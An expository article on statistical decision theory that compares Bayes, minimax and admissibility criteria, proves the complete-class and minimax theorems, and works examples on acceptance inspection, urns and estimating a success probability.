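# When Worst-Case Decision Rules Are Also Bayes Rules, and What This Means for Choosing Policies for Unknown Deployment Contexts

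## Policies, contexts and three standards of choice

Statistical decision theory treats drawing a conclusion from data as a choice among actions, where the loss from each action depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its central difficulty is comparing decision rules when the better rule depends on those facts. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed the theory in papers from 1939 to 1949, and *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gave it the general form that textbooks still follow.

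The theory applies wherever someone has to commit to a rule before learning where it will operate. For example, a manufacturer programs a controller for machines that will run at sites its engineers have never seen, or a purchasing department writes one inspection rule for both careful and careless suppliers. Wald's book contains three standards for such a choice. The chooser can assign probabilities to the possible situations and take the rule with the lowest average loss, take the rule with the lowest worst-case loss, or only reject any rule that another rule beats in every situation. Under conditions that Wald made precise, these standards largely lead to the same rules, even though they seem to express rival attitudes to uncertainty.

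### The parts of a decision problem

One of Wald's examples is acceptance inspection. A buyer must accept or reject a large lot of manufactured units, an unknown fraction of which are defective. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the buyer decides from a small sample.

The *context* $\theta$ is the unknown state of the world, here the fraction of defectives. (Statisticians usually call it the "state of nature" or "parameter".) The *observation* $x$ is what the chooser sees before acting, here the sample, and $f(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of seeing $x$ in context $\theta$. A *policy* $\delta$, or decision rule, assigns an action $a = \delta(x)$ to every possible observation. The *loss* $L(\theta, a)$ measures how bad action $a$ is in context $\theta$. For the lot, Wald proposed a loss proportional to how far the fraction of defectives lies on the wrong side of an acceptable level.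 Where such fine grading is hard to justify, he allowed a cruder loss of 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one.

The *risk* of a policy in a context is its expected loss there:

$$r(\theta, \delta) = \sum_x L(\theta, \delta(x))\, f(x \mid \theta).$$

An integral replaces the sum when observations vary continuously, and Wald also adds the expected cost of gathering the observations.

Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of units are defective in a good lot and 50 percent in a bad lot, that the buyer inspects two units, and that a wrong decision carries a loss of 1. A policy's risk is then its probability of making a wrong decision. The policy "reject if either unit is defective" wrongly rejects a good lot unless both units are sound, so its risk there is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. It wrongly accepts a bad lot if both units are sound, so its risk there is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A more lenient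 policy, which rejects only if both units are defective, has a risk of 0.01 in a good lot and 0.75 in a bad one.

These figures already average over which two units are drawn from the crate. The buyer does not know which two will come out, but does know how likely each result is in a good lot and in a bad one. The quality of the lot is still unknown after this averaging, and "context" refers only to unknowns of that kind. If an engineer knows how often it rains at each of two sites but not which site will receive the machine, the site is a context, while the rain is already included in the average for each site.

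The distinction between lots and samples matters most when policies are judged by their worst case. If the worst case ranged over samples as well as lots, every policy in the inspection problem would have a worst loss of 1, because any sample the buyer might see can come from either kind of lot, and whatever the buyer does is wrong for one of them. All policies would then tie, and comparing their worst losses could not help the buyer choose.

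The same scheme covers policies that act many times. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) apply it in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* to an agent that learns by acting in an unknown environment. The environment is the context, the history of states and actions so far is the observation, and a policy assigns an action to each history. They maximize reward where Wald minimizes loss, which only changes the sign. Like Wald, they average over chance events within an environment before comparing environments.

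### Probabilities over contexts and over policies

A *prior* $\pi$ is a probability distribution over contexts, fixed before any observation. It turns the risks of a policy into a single number, the *average risk*:

$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, r(\theta, \delta).$$

If the buyer thinks good and bad lots are equally likely, the stricter inspection policy has an average risk of (0.19 + 0.25)/2 = 0.22, and the lenient one has an average risk of 0.38.

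A *mixed policy* also involves probabilities, but the chooser sets them. Before acting, the chooser draws one policy from a list $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_n$ with fixed probabilities $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ and follows it. A policy that involves no such draw is *pure*. In every context the risk of the mixture is the weighted average of the risks of its components, a fact that Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis*, state as

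$$r\Big(\theta, \sum_i w_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\, r(\theta, \delta_i).$$

The chooser can instead draw a fresh action after each observation. In finite problems this gives the same set of attainable risks, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use the two forms interchangeably. Priors and mixtures are easy to confuse because both supply the weights in an average. A prior gives the actual or assumed probability of each context, while a mixture gives the probability that the chooser will pick each policy when choosing at random.

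*Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (2013) objects to averaging over observations because the risk then gives no special role to the data actually observed. On this view, a buyer holding two sound units has little reason to care what the policy would have done with two broken ones.

The objection is much weaker for a chooser with a prior. In *Statistical Decision Theory*, Rougier (2017) proves that, when the set of actions is finite, one can find the policy with the lowest average risk one observation at a time. For each $x$, one updates the prior on $x$ and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. With equal prior weights on good and bad lots, two sound units favor a good lot by 0.81 to 0.25, so the buyer accepts. One defective favors a bad lot by 0.50 to 0.18, and two defectives favor it by 0.25 to 0.01, so the buyer rejects in both cases.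 The buyer again arrives at the stricter policy, but without considering samples that were not observed. Someone who judges policies by worst-case risk cannot work one observation at a time, because how good an action is after one observation depends on what the policy does after the others.

### The three standards

A *Bayes policy* for a prior $\pi$ has the lowest average risk under it:

$$r(\pi, \delta^*) \le r(\pi, \delta) \quad \text{for every available } \delta.$$

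A *minimax policy* has the lowest worst-case risk:

$$\max_\theta r(\theta, \delta^*) \le \max_\theta r(\theta, \delta) \quad \text{for every available } \delta.$$

A policy $\delta$ is *admissible* if no other policy *dominates* it, that is, if there is no available $\delta'$ with

$$r(\theta, \delta') \le r(\theta, \delta) \text{ for all } \theta, \quad \text{and} \quad r(\theta, \delta') < r(\theta, \delta) \text{ for at least one } \theta.$$

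With finitely many contexts, checking dominance means comparing two policies' lists of risks entry by entry. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) calls such a list a "risk vector". The risk vectors of all available policies make up the *risk set*.

Under any of the standards, the chooser must know which contexts are possible, the loss from each action in each context, and how likely each observation is in each context. The Bayes standard also requires a prior. Wald regarded a Bayes policy as the best solution when a prior exists and the experimenter knows it. But he thought that in many statistical problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that when one does exist, it is usually unknown. For those cases he considered the minimax policy reasonable "in general".

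The minimax chooser needs no probabilities over contexts but depends more heavily on which contexts are listed. Adding one context with very high losses can change the choice, however improbable that context is, because the calculation does not use probabilities.

Robbins (1951), in a review also titled *Statistical decision functions*, explained that a standard of choice is needed because no policy minimizes the risk in every context. He saw the Bayes and minimax solutions as extremes of optimism and pessimism about Nature, with most statisticians between them, having vague feelings about how often the various contexts occur. He doubted that minimax policies would be of much use in statistics because of an example in Wald's book, where the task is to estimate an unknown success probability $\theta$ from $N$ trials. The ordinary estimate, the observed proportion of successes, has risk $\theta(1-\theta)/N$,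 while the minimax estimate has the constant risk $1/[2(1+\sqrt{N})]^2$. With 10,000 trials, the minimax estimate is better only when $\theta$ is between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even there the ordinary estimate's risk is at most 2 percent higher. At $\theta = 0.1$, the minimax estimate has about 2.7 times the risk of the ordinary one. Robbins found it "very hard to believe in the superiority of the minimax estimate" here, and it is hard to disagree with him without some reason to expect $\theta$ to be near one half.

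*Decision Theory* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, points out that an insurer using minimax would sell a policy only to buyers willing to pay more in premiums than they could ever receive in benefits. But the notes recommend minimax without reservation for a game against an intelligent opponent who may know the decision-maker's randomized rule. The two cases differ in whether anyone is trying to bring about the worst context.

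### An example with two contexts

This example has two contexts, A and B, and three policies, P, Q and R. Either there is no observation or the figures are already averages over it, so loss and risk are equal.

| Policy | Loss in A | Loss in B | Worst loss | Average loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Q | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who guards against the worst case picks R, whose loss is never more than 4, while someone who thinks A and B are equally likely picks Q, whose average loss is 3. The Bayes choice depends on the prior. If A has probability 3/4, the average losses are 2 for P, 4.5 for Q and 4 for R, so P is best.

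Admissibility settles nothing among these three. P is the best policy in A and Q the best in B, so no pure policy can dominate either of them. R does worse than P in A and better in B; against Q it is the other way round. As long as the chooser must take one of the three outright, all of them are admissible. (Some policy has zero loss in each context, so these losses are also *regrets*, meaning losses in excess of the best achievable in that context.)

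The choices of R and Q also depend on how the losses in A compare with those in B. Suppose the chooser has overstated every loss in B by a factor of four. The corrected losses are (0, 2) for P, (6, 0) for Q and (4, 1) for R. P now has the lowest worst loss, 2, and also the lowest average under equal weights, 1. But no dominance relation has changed, because rescaling a column preserves the order within it. Admissibility therefore requires the chooser to know less than the other standards do, since it needs neither a prior nor a common scale for comparing losses in A and B.

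### Excluding and selecting

Admissibility demands so little that it rarely yields a choice. Kasy (2026), in *Statistical decision theory*, contrasts partial and complete orderings of policies. Dominance gives only a partial ordering, so many pairs, such as P and Q, have no ranking. A weighted average or a worst case gives a complete ordering, in which any two policies compare as better, worse or tied, so the chooser can take the highest-ranked one. Kasy also draws a parallel with welfare economics, with contexts in place of people. Admissibility corresponds to Pareto efficiency, a prior to the weights a planner gives to different people, and minimax to a concern for the worst-off person alone.

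Dominance can still rule out some options. In *STAT 801 Lecture 24*, from Simon Fraser University, a commuter chooses how to get to work without knowing the weather. Staying at home has a loss of 25 in rain or sun, and every other option has a loss of at most 8, so staying at home is ruled out whatever the forecast. But driving has a loss of 3 in rain and 5 in sun, while cycling has a loss of 8 in rain and 0 in sun, so dominance cannot rank those two.

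Lecture notes from the University of Bath, also titled *Statistical Decision Theory*, compare ways of estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error. The sample median has about 57 percent more risk than the sample average whatever the true mean is, so it is inadmissible. A fixed guess that ignores the data has a risk equal to the squared distance between the guess and the true mean. The sample average does not dominate it, because the guess has zero risk if it is right. A policy can therefore be admissible even if few people would want to use it.

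An admissible policy also need not be a better choice than an inadmissible one. A third policy, S, with losses (7, 1), shows why. Q dominates S, so S is inadmissible. P is admissible but does not dominate S, and a chooser who moved from S to P would do much worse if the context turned out to be B. Rougier warns that inadmissibility justifies replacing a policy only with one that dominates it, and that the chooser may not know which one that is. Robbins made a related point about Wald's main theorem. Even after the chooser has discarded as many policies as possible without loss, so many usually remain that narrowing them to one requires a further criterion.

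Bayes and minimax are such criteria, and they select different policies in the table. This difference might be superficial, because equal weights are only one prior and another might give R the lowest average loss. The list of three policies may also be too short, since a suitable mixture of P and Q has a lower risk than R in both contexts. The general question is when a minimax policy is also a Bayes policy for some prior, and when every admissible policy is.

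For minimax and Bayes, Duanmu and colleagues express the question as an equation, the *minimax equality*:

$$\inf_\delta \sup_\theta r(\theta, \delta) = \sup_\pi \inf_\delta r(\pi, \delta).$$

Here "inf" and "sup" mean the lowest and highest values, or the limits of those values where nothing attains them. The left side is the smallest worst-case risk that any policy can guarantee. The right side is the average risk of the best available policy when the chooser knows the prior and the prior is the one that makes this risk highest. The left side can never be smaller than the right, because a guarantee that holds in every context also holds on average under every prior. Whether it is strictly larger depends on which contexts are possible and which policies the chooser may use.

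## Why the standards agree when contexts are few and policies can be mixed

The minimax equality holds when there are finitely many contexts, the chooser can mix policies freely, and losses cannot fall without limit. The first two conditions also ensure that every admissible policy is a Bayes policy for some prior. Both theorems rest on the geometric fact that a straight line can pass between two convex shapes that do not overlap.

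### From games to statistics

The equality comes from game theory. In 1928 John von Neumann studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each player chooses, possibly at random, from a finite list of strategies. He proved that the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff the other can hold them to. Wald described this as a kind of stability. If both players use minimax strategies, neither can do better by learning the other's strategy, so neither has a reason to change.

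The proof below separates two convex sets, which is an argument from the theory of linear inequalities. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues that von Neumann did not see his minimax theorem as part of that theory in 1928. He gave a completely different proof in 1944.

Wald reached the same theorem through statistics. His 1939 paper already contained risk functions and Bayes and minimax solutions, but he said he recognized the connection with games only in 1945. He translated the statistical problem into a game in which Nature picks the context and the experimenter picks the policy. A prior is then a mixed strategy for Nature, and a Bayes policy is the experimenter's best reply to it.

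Wald admitted that the analogy with a game is imperfect, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk. He thought it perhaps not unreasonable to act as if Nature did, but he considered game theory fundamental even for someone who rejects that attitude, because it leads to results about which policies are admissible. The theorems in this section hold whether or not anyone is working against the chooser, because they are about sets of numbers.

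Those results concern *complete classes*. A set of policies is a complete class if, for every policy outside it, some policy inside dominates that one. A chooser can therefore consider only policies in the class without losing anything. Wald credited the idea to the statistician Erich Lehmann, who found the first such class for a special type of hypothesis test. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) proved a much more general result, and by 1950 Wald had shown that the Bayes policies form a complete class under very general conditions. His book uses more advanced mathematics because it covers infinitely many contexts, but the finite case can be proved with a picture and a short argument.

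### Drawing the risk set

With two contexts, we can plot each policy as a point, with its risk in A on the horizontal axis and its risk in B on the vertical axis. In the example, P is at (0, 8), Q is at (6, 0) and R is at (4, 4). Better policies lie further down and to the left. One policy dominates another if its point is lower or further left, and neither higher nor further right.

A mixture of P and Q lies on the straight segment between them, because its risk in each context is the weighted average of theirs. If the chooser can mix any two policies, the risk set is *convex*, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. With finitely many pure policies and two contexts, the risk set is a polygon with some of the pure policies at its corners, in this case the triangle PQR.

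*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington, shows why drawing an action at random after each observation adds nothing to this set. Any such policy is equivalent to a mixture of pure policies. The weight on each pure policy is the product, over all possible observations, of the probability that the original policy takes the same action as the pure policy.

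A prior sets a direction in the picture. If A has probability $p$, all points $(x, y)$ with the same average risk $c$ lie on the line

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = c.$$

Raising $c$ slides the line up and to the right without turning it, while raising $p$ makes it steeper. To find the Bayes policies for a given prior, Rougier starts with a line entirely below the risk set and raises $c$ until the line first touches the set. The points it touches are the Bayes policies. With $p = 1/2$ the line first touches the triangle at Q, and with $p = 3/4$ at P. No line touches R first, because R lies on the far side of the segment PQ. This is a problem only when the chooser cannot mix policies.

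We can find the minimax policy in a similar way. The points whose worst risk is at most $c$ form a region with a square corner at $(c, c)$, extending down and to the left. We raise $c$ until this region first meets the risk set. The same arguments hold for $m$ contexts, except that the risk set lies in $m$-dimensional space and a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension $m-1$, replaces the line.

### Every admissible policy is Bayes for some prior

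Let $K$ be the risk set for $m$ contexts, and let $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_m)$ be the risk vector of an admissible policy. Let $T$ be the region of strictly lower risks:

$$T = \{\,t : t_i < s_i \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

No point of $K$ lies in $T$, because a policy with such a risk vector would dominate the admissible one. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. In other words, there are weights $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

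$$\sum_i v_i t_i \;\le\; c \;\le\; \sum_i v_i z_i \quad \text{for all } t \in T \text{ and } z \in K.$$

None of the weights can be negative. If $v_j$ were negative, choosing points of $T$ with lower and lower values of $t_j$ would eventually make the sum on the left exceed $c$. The weights therefore have a positive total, and dividing each by that total gives a prior $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m$, since the resulting numbers are non-negative and add up to 1.

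Points of $T$ come as close to $s$ as one likes, so the inequality on the left also holds for $s$ itself. This gives

$$\sum_i \pi_i s_i \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i z_i \quad \text{for all } z \in K,$$

which means that no available policy has a lower average risk under $\pi$. The admissible policy is therefore Bayes for $\pi$.

The separating step relies on convexity. Suppose first that there is a gap between two closed convex sets, one of them bounded. Then the hyperplane that bisects the segment between their closest points at right angles separates them. If a point of the first set lay on the second set's side of this hyperplane, then by convexity the first set would contain the whole segment from its closest point to that point. Moving a short way along this segment would bring us nearer to the second set, which contradicts the choice of closest points. Without convexity, one set can wrap around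 the other so that no hyperplane separates them.

$K$ and $T$ meet at $s$, so there is no gap between them. With finitely many pure policies, one can move $T$ away from $K$ by a small distance $\varepsilon$, separate the sets, and convert the weights into a prior as before. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these priors converges to a prior under which $s$ has the lowest average risk. The general separating hyperplane theorem covers risk sets of other shapes.

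Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, points out that this theorem requires the risk set only to be convex, which mixing guarantees. One of the paper's risk sets contains the point (0, 0) together with points whose first coordinate is positive, however small, and whose second coordinate is as low as one likes. No policy dominates (0, 0), because every other policy does worse in the first context. It is a Bayes policy, but only for the prior that puts all its weight on the first context.

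The proof also works under a weaker assumption than admissibility, namely that no available policy has strictly lower risk than the given policy in every context. Conversely, if one policy has strictly lower risk than another in every context, its average risk is lower under every prior, so the other policy cannot be Bayes. Therefore, with finitely many contexts and free mixing, a policy is Bayes for some prior exactly when no available policy has strictly lower risk than it in every context.

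Completeness also requires that a chooser who discards an inadmissible policy have an admissible one that dominates it. If there are finitely many pure policies, then for any policy with risk vector $s$, we can choose a point of $K$ with the smallest coordinate sum among those with no coordinate higher than the corresponding coordinate of $s$. No point of $K$ dominates this one, because a dominating point would also meet that condition and have a smaller sum. The chosen point is therefore the risk vector of an admissible policy, which dominates the original policy if the original was inadmissible. Since every admissible policy is Bayes, the Bayes policies form a complete class.

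This step requires the smallest sum to occur at a point of the risk set $K$, which can fail if $K$ lacks part of its boundary. Suppose that policy $n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, has a loss of $1 + 1/n$ in both contexts. Each policy dominates the one before it, so none is admissible. Requiring $K$ to be *closed*, so that it contains the limits of its points, rules this out. The textbook condition is only that $K$ be "closed from below", meaning that it contains its lower-left boundary.

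### What the theorem leaves to choose from

The University of Washington notes contain an example with observations. One urn holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and the other holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns and has to say which urn it was. Answering "urn 2" when the ball came from urn 1 costs 10, and the opposite mistake costs 6. There are eight pure policies, since each of three colors can lead to either answer. Four of them survive:

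| Answer "urn 1" when the ball is | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Bayes when the prior probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 10 | 0 | 0 to 6/41 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | 6/41 to 6/11 |
| green or blue | 1 | 3.6 | 6/11 to 12/17 |
| any color | 0 | 6 | 12/17 to 1 |

As the prior probability of urn 1 rises, the line turns and the first point of contact moves from one corner of the risk set to the next. At 6/11, the line touches the whole edge between "green" and "green or blue", so both policies and all their mixtures are Bayes. The other four pure policies are inadmissible. For example, answering "urn 1" for green or red has risks of 2 and 3.6, while "green or blue" has a lower risk under urn 1 and the same risk under urn 2.

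A draw from urn 1 is 3.5 times as likely to be green as a draw from urn 2, while the ratio is 1/2 for blue and 1/4 for red. Each surviving policy has a threshold and answers "urn 1" when the ratio is above it. Henrik Hult's lecture notes, also titled *Decision Theory*, prove this in general for two contexts and two actions, as a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. The admissible policies are those that compare the ratio with a threshold and randomize, if at all, only when the two are equal. The theorem does not determine which threshold to use.

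### The minimax equality

The same separating argument proves the minimax equality. Let $V$ be its left side, the lowest worst-case risk that policies can achieve or approach, and assume that losses have a lower limit, so that $V$ is finite. This time, let $T$ be the region in which every coordinate is below $V$. No policy has its risk vector in $T$, since its worst-case risk would then be below $V$. A hyperplane again separates $T$ from the risk set, and its weights again give a prior, which one can call $\pi^*$. Points of $T$ come as close as one likes to $(V, \ldots, V)$, whose average is $V$ under any prior, so

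$$r(\pi^*, \delta) \ge V \quad \text{for every available } \delta.$$

Therefore, even a chooser who knows that the prior is $\pi^*$ cannot get the average risk below $V$, so the right side of the equality is at least $V$. The right side can never exceed the left, so the two are equal. This makes $\pi^*$ a *least favorable prior*, a prior that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible.

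This argument does not require the risk set to be closed. In the example with losses of $1 + 1/n$, both sides of the equality are 1 and every prior is least favorable, even though no minimax policy exists. Hult's notes use closedness only to show that some policy attains the value $V$. With finitely many pure policies, the risk set is always closed, so a minimax policy always exists.

When a minimax policy $\delta^*$ exists, it is a Bayes policy for every least favorable prior $\pi^*$. Its risk is at most $V$ in every context, so its average risk under $\pi^*$ is also at most $V$. No policy has an average below $V$ under $\pi^*$, so the average for $\delta^*$ is exactly $V$. Since the risk of $\delta^*$ never exceeds $V$, it must equal $V$ in every context to which $\pi^*$ gives positive weight. It may be lower in contexts with zero weight.

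Chaganty also shows that requiring a lower limit on losses is stricter than necessary. His example is the risk set of all points with $x + y \ge 0$, where the chooser can lower the loss in one context by any amount by accepting an equal increase in the other. This is like being able to bet any sum at even odds on which context holds. If the contexts have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, larger bets on the likelier one lower the average loss without limit, so no Bayes policy exists for that prior. The minimax equality still holds, with a value of 0 and equal probabilities as the least favorable prior. The risk set only needs at least one point on its lower-left boundary.

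### Solving the example

Suppose the chooser follows P with probability $w$ and Q otherwise. The expected loss is $6(1-w)$ in A and $8w$ in B. Raising $w$ lowers the loss in A and increases the loss in B, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$6(1-w) = 8w, \qquad w = 3/7.$$

The mixture $\tfrac{3}{7}P + \tfrac{4}{7}Q$ loses 24/7, or about 3.43, in both contexts, compared with 4 for R.

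To find the least favorable prior, let $p$ be the probability of A. Q has an average loss of $6p$, P has an average loss of $8(1-p)$, and R always averages 4. The smaller of Q's and P's average losses is largest when the two are equal, at $p = 4/7$, where both are 24/7. The least favorable prior is therefore 4/7 on A and 3/7 on B.

The mixture keeps the loss to at most 24/7 in every context. No policy can guarantee less, because every policy averages at least 24/7 under the prior. A reader can therefore confirm that the mixture is minimax by computing the averages of P, Q and R under the prior, without searching through other mixtures.

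The prior favors A, where P is the better policy, while the mixture favors Q. The mixture is chosen to limit the worst-case loss, so it uses P less often, because a mistake with P loses 8 and a mistake with Q loses only 6. The prior is the one that makes P and Q equally good on average, so it has to give more weight to A, where Q's smaller loss occurs.

In the urn problem, the minimax policy chooses urn 1 for a green ball and urn 2 for a red one. For a blue ball, it chooses urn 1 with probability 9/22. Its risk is 24/11, or about 2.18, for both urns, and the least favorable prior gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11. The best pure policy has a worst-case risk of 3, so randomizing on a single color reduces the worst-case risk by more than a quarter.

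### Converses that fail, and how to repair them

The theorems show that every admissible policy is Bayes for some prior, and that every minimax policy is Bayes for a least favorable prior. The converses can fail, since small examples show that a Bayes policy can be inadmissible and that a policy that is Bayes for a least favorable prior may not be minimax.

**Bayes policies and admissibility.** A Bayes policy can be inadmissible if the prior gives some context zero weight, because the policy's loss there doesn't affect its average. If we add to the example a policy with losses (0, 9), P dominates it, since P has losses (0, 8). But if the prior puts all its weight on A, both policies have an average loss of zero, so both are Bayes.

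A Bayes policy is admissible if its prior has *full support*, meaning that the prior gives every context positive weight. A policy that dominated it would have lower risk in at least one context and no higher risk in the others, so its average risk would be lower, which is impossible because a Bayes policy has the lowest average risk. A Bayes policy is also admissible if all Bayes policies for its prior have the same risk vector, because any policy that dominated it would also be Bayes and would have a different risk vector. In the original example, P is the only Bayes policy when A is certain, so it is admissible even though that prior gives B no weight.

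Rougier states the finite theorem as an equivalence: a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior with full support. This is right when there are finitely many pure policies. The risk set then has flat sides, so with two contexts, a vertical or horizontal line touching it at an admissible point can be tilted slightly without cutting into the set. The equivalence can fail when the boundary is curved. Suppose the truth is 0 in context A and 1 in context B, and the chooser picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 under squared-error loss. The losses are $a^2$ in A and $(1-a)^2$ in B, and the Bayes choice is $a = 1-p$, where $p$ is the prior probability of A. Choosing $a = 0$ is admissible, since no other choice has zero loss in A. But it is Bayes only when $p = 1$, which gives B zero probability.

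*"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) describes the same gap in welfare economics. Some Pareto optimal outcomes do not maximize any sum in which everyone's utility has positive weight. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that every such outcome is a limit of outcomes that do maximize such a sum. In the guessing problem, $a = 0$ is the limit of the Bayes choices as $p$ approaches 1. But not every limit belongs on the list, because with more than two people, or contexts, some limits are dominated. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) identifies exactly which policies belong in the smallest complete class when there are finitely many contexts and decisions.

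**Minimax policies and admissibility.** Suppose there are only two policies, with losses (5, 1) and (5, 4) in contexts A and B. Both have a worst loss of 5, so both are minimax, although the first dominates the second. Every choice loses 5 in A, so the minimax standard gives no reason to prefer the smaller loss in B. The least favorable prior puts all its weight on A.

A unique minimax policy must be admissible, because any policy that dominated it would have a worst-case risk at least as low and so would also be minimax. Minimax policies are also admissible when there is a least favorable prior with full support, since every minimax policy is Bayes for that prior. The mixture of P and Q is admissible for this second reason. If neither condition holds, the chooser can still pick a minimax policy that is admissible. Chaganty's version of the minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists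 when the risk set is closed from below and has a lower-left boundary.

Under the least favorable prior, which puts 4/7 on A and 3/7 on B, P and Q are both Bayes, and so is every mixture of them. But P can lose 8 and Q can lose 6, and among all these policies only the mixture with weights 3/7 and 4/7 is minimax. Such ties are unavoidable whenever the minimax policy is a mixture. The mixture's average loss under the least favorable prior is the lowest any policy can achieve. If any policy it uses had a higher average loss, another would need a lower one to compensate, which is impossible. Every policy in the mixture is therefore Bayes for that prior.

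This makes it hard to find a minimax policy by first estimating the least favorable prior and then computing a best reply. The least favorable prior gives A a probability of about 0.5714. If the estimate is 0.571, the best reply is Q, with a worst loss of 6, and if it is 0.572, the best reply is P, with a worst loss of 8. More decimal places do not help, because the best reply to any prior other than the exact one is a pure policy.

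According to Hult's notes, a policy is minimax if it is Bayes for some prior and its risk in every context is no higher than its average risk under that prior. The prior is then least favorable. A Bayes policy with the same risk in every context always meets this condition. Equal risks alone are not enough, since R loses 4 in both contexts and is not minimax once policies can be mixed.

If a minimax policy exists and the least favorable prior has only one Bayes policy, the two policies must be the same. This happens in the guessing problem with squared error. The lowest average loss is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The only Bayes choice there is $a = 1/2$, which has a loss of 1/4 in both contexts. With squared error, a small error in the prior raises the worst loss only slightly. At $p = 0.51$ the Bayes choice is $a = 0.49$, and its worst loss is about 0.26.

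## Least favorable priors and what changes them

With two contexts, one can find a least favorable prior by finding where the average losses of two policies cross. With many contexts, or a continuous range of them, statisticians usually guess a prior, work out its Bayes policy, and check that the policy's risk in any context never exceeds its average risk under the prior. This method solves several standard problems exactly. The least favorable priors in these solutions change with the sample size and the loss function, although neither affects how likely any context is.

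### Why the check is enough

Let $\delta_\pi$ be a Bayes policy for a prior $\pi$, and suppose that

$$r(\theta, \delta_\pi) \le r(\pi, \delta_\pi) \quad \text{for every context } \theta.$$

Lecture notes from Lund University, *Minimax Estimation*, prove that $\delta_\pi$ is then minimax and $\pi$ is least favorable. Take any other policy $\delta$. Its worst-case risk is at least its average risk under $\pi$, because a maximum is never below an average. That average is at least the average for $\delta_\pi$, because $\delta_\pi$ is Bayes. And by assumption, the average for $\delta_\pi$ is at least its worst-case risk. Together,

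$$\sup_\theta r(\theta, \delta) \;\ge\; r(\pi, \delta) \;\ge\; r(\pi, \delta_\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_\theta r(\theta, \delta_\pi).$$

So no policy has a lower worst-case risk than $\delta_\pi$. If $\delta_\pi$ is the only Bayes policy for $\pi$, the middle inequality is strict, and $\delta_\pi$ is the only minimax policy.

For the prior, take any other prior $\pi'$. The best reply to $\pi'$ does at least as well against it as $\delta_\pi$ does, so

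$$\inf_\delta r(\pi', \delta) \;\le\; r(\pi', \delta_\pi) \;\le\; \sup_\theta r(\theta, \delta_\pi) \;\le\; r(\pi, \delta_\pi).$$

No prior can therefore force a higher average risk than $\pi$ does.

Neither argument uses a separating hyperplane, so someone who already has a candidate prior can check it even with infinitely many contexts and with policies that the chooser cannot mix. Having finitely many contexts and being able to mix policies matter for proving that a suitable prior exists.

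An average equals the maximum only if all the weight falls where the maximum occurs. The check therefore succeeds exactly when the prior gives weight only to contexts where the risk of its own Bayes policy is highest. The easiest way to meet this condition is to find a Bayes policy with the same risk in every context, and many textbook solutions start this way.

A prior that narrowly fails the check still bounds the minimax risk. *Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification* (2026) uses the Bayes policy's average risk as the lower bound and its worst-case risk as the upper bound. In the guessing problem with squared error, a prior probability of 0.51 for A gives bounds of 0.2499 and 0.2601, and the true value is 0.25. In the example with P, Q and R, a prior probability of 0.571 for A gives bounds of 3.426 and 6, and the true value is about 3.429. The lower bound is very close to the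 true value in both problems, but the upper bound is far from it in the second.

### Estimating a success probability

Robbins based his doubts about minimax policies on the problem of estimating a success probability $\theta$ from $n$ independent trials. The chooser sees the number of successes $X$, and the loss is squared error. Every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is a possible context.

A convenient family of guesses is the *Beta distribution* with parameters $a$ and $b$, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. After $x$ successes, updating multiplies this density by $\theta^x(1-\theta)^{n-x}$, which gives another Beta distribution, with parameters $a+x$ and $b+n-x$. Under squared error the best estimate is the mean of the updated distribution:

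$$\delta(x) = \frac{x+a}{n+a+b}.$$

The risk of this estimate is its variance plus its squared bias. Since $X$ has mean $n\theta$ and variance $n\theta(1-\theta)$,

$$r(\theta,\delta) = \frac{n\theta(1-\theta) + \big(a-(a+b)\theta\big)^2}{(n+a+b)^2} = \frac{a^2 + \big(n-2a(a+b)\big)\theta + \big((a+b)^2-n\big)\theta^2}{(n+a+b)^2}.$$

The risk is constant only if the coefficients of $\theta$ and $\theta^2$ are both zero. The second requires $a+b=\sqrt n$, and the first then requires $a = \sqrt n/2$, so $b = \sqrt n/2$ as well. The prior Beta$(\sqrt n/2, \sqrt n/2)$ therefore gives

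$$\delta(X) = \frac{X+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n}, \qquad r(\theta,\delta) = \frac{n/4}{(n+\sqrt n)^2} = \frac{1}{4(\sqrt n+1)^2}.$$

This estimate is Bayes and has constant risk, so it is minimax. It is the only minimax estimate, because this prior has only one Bayes estimate under squared error.

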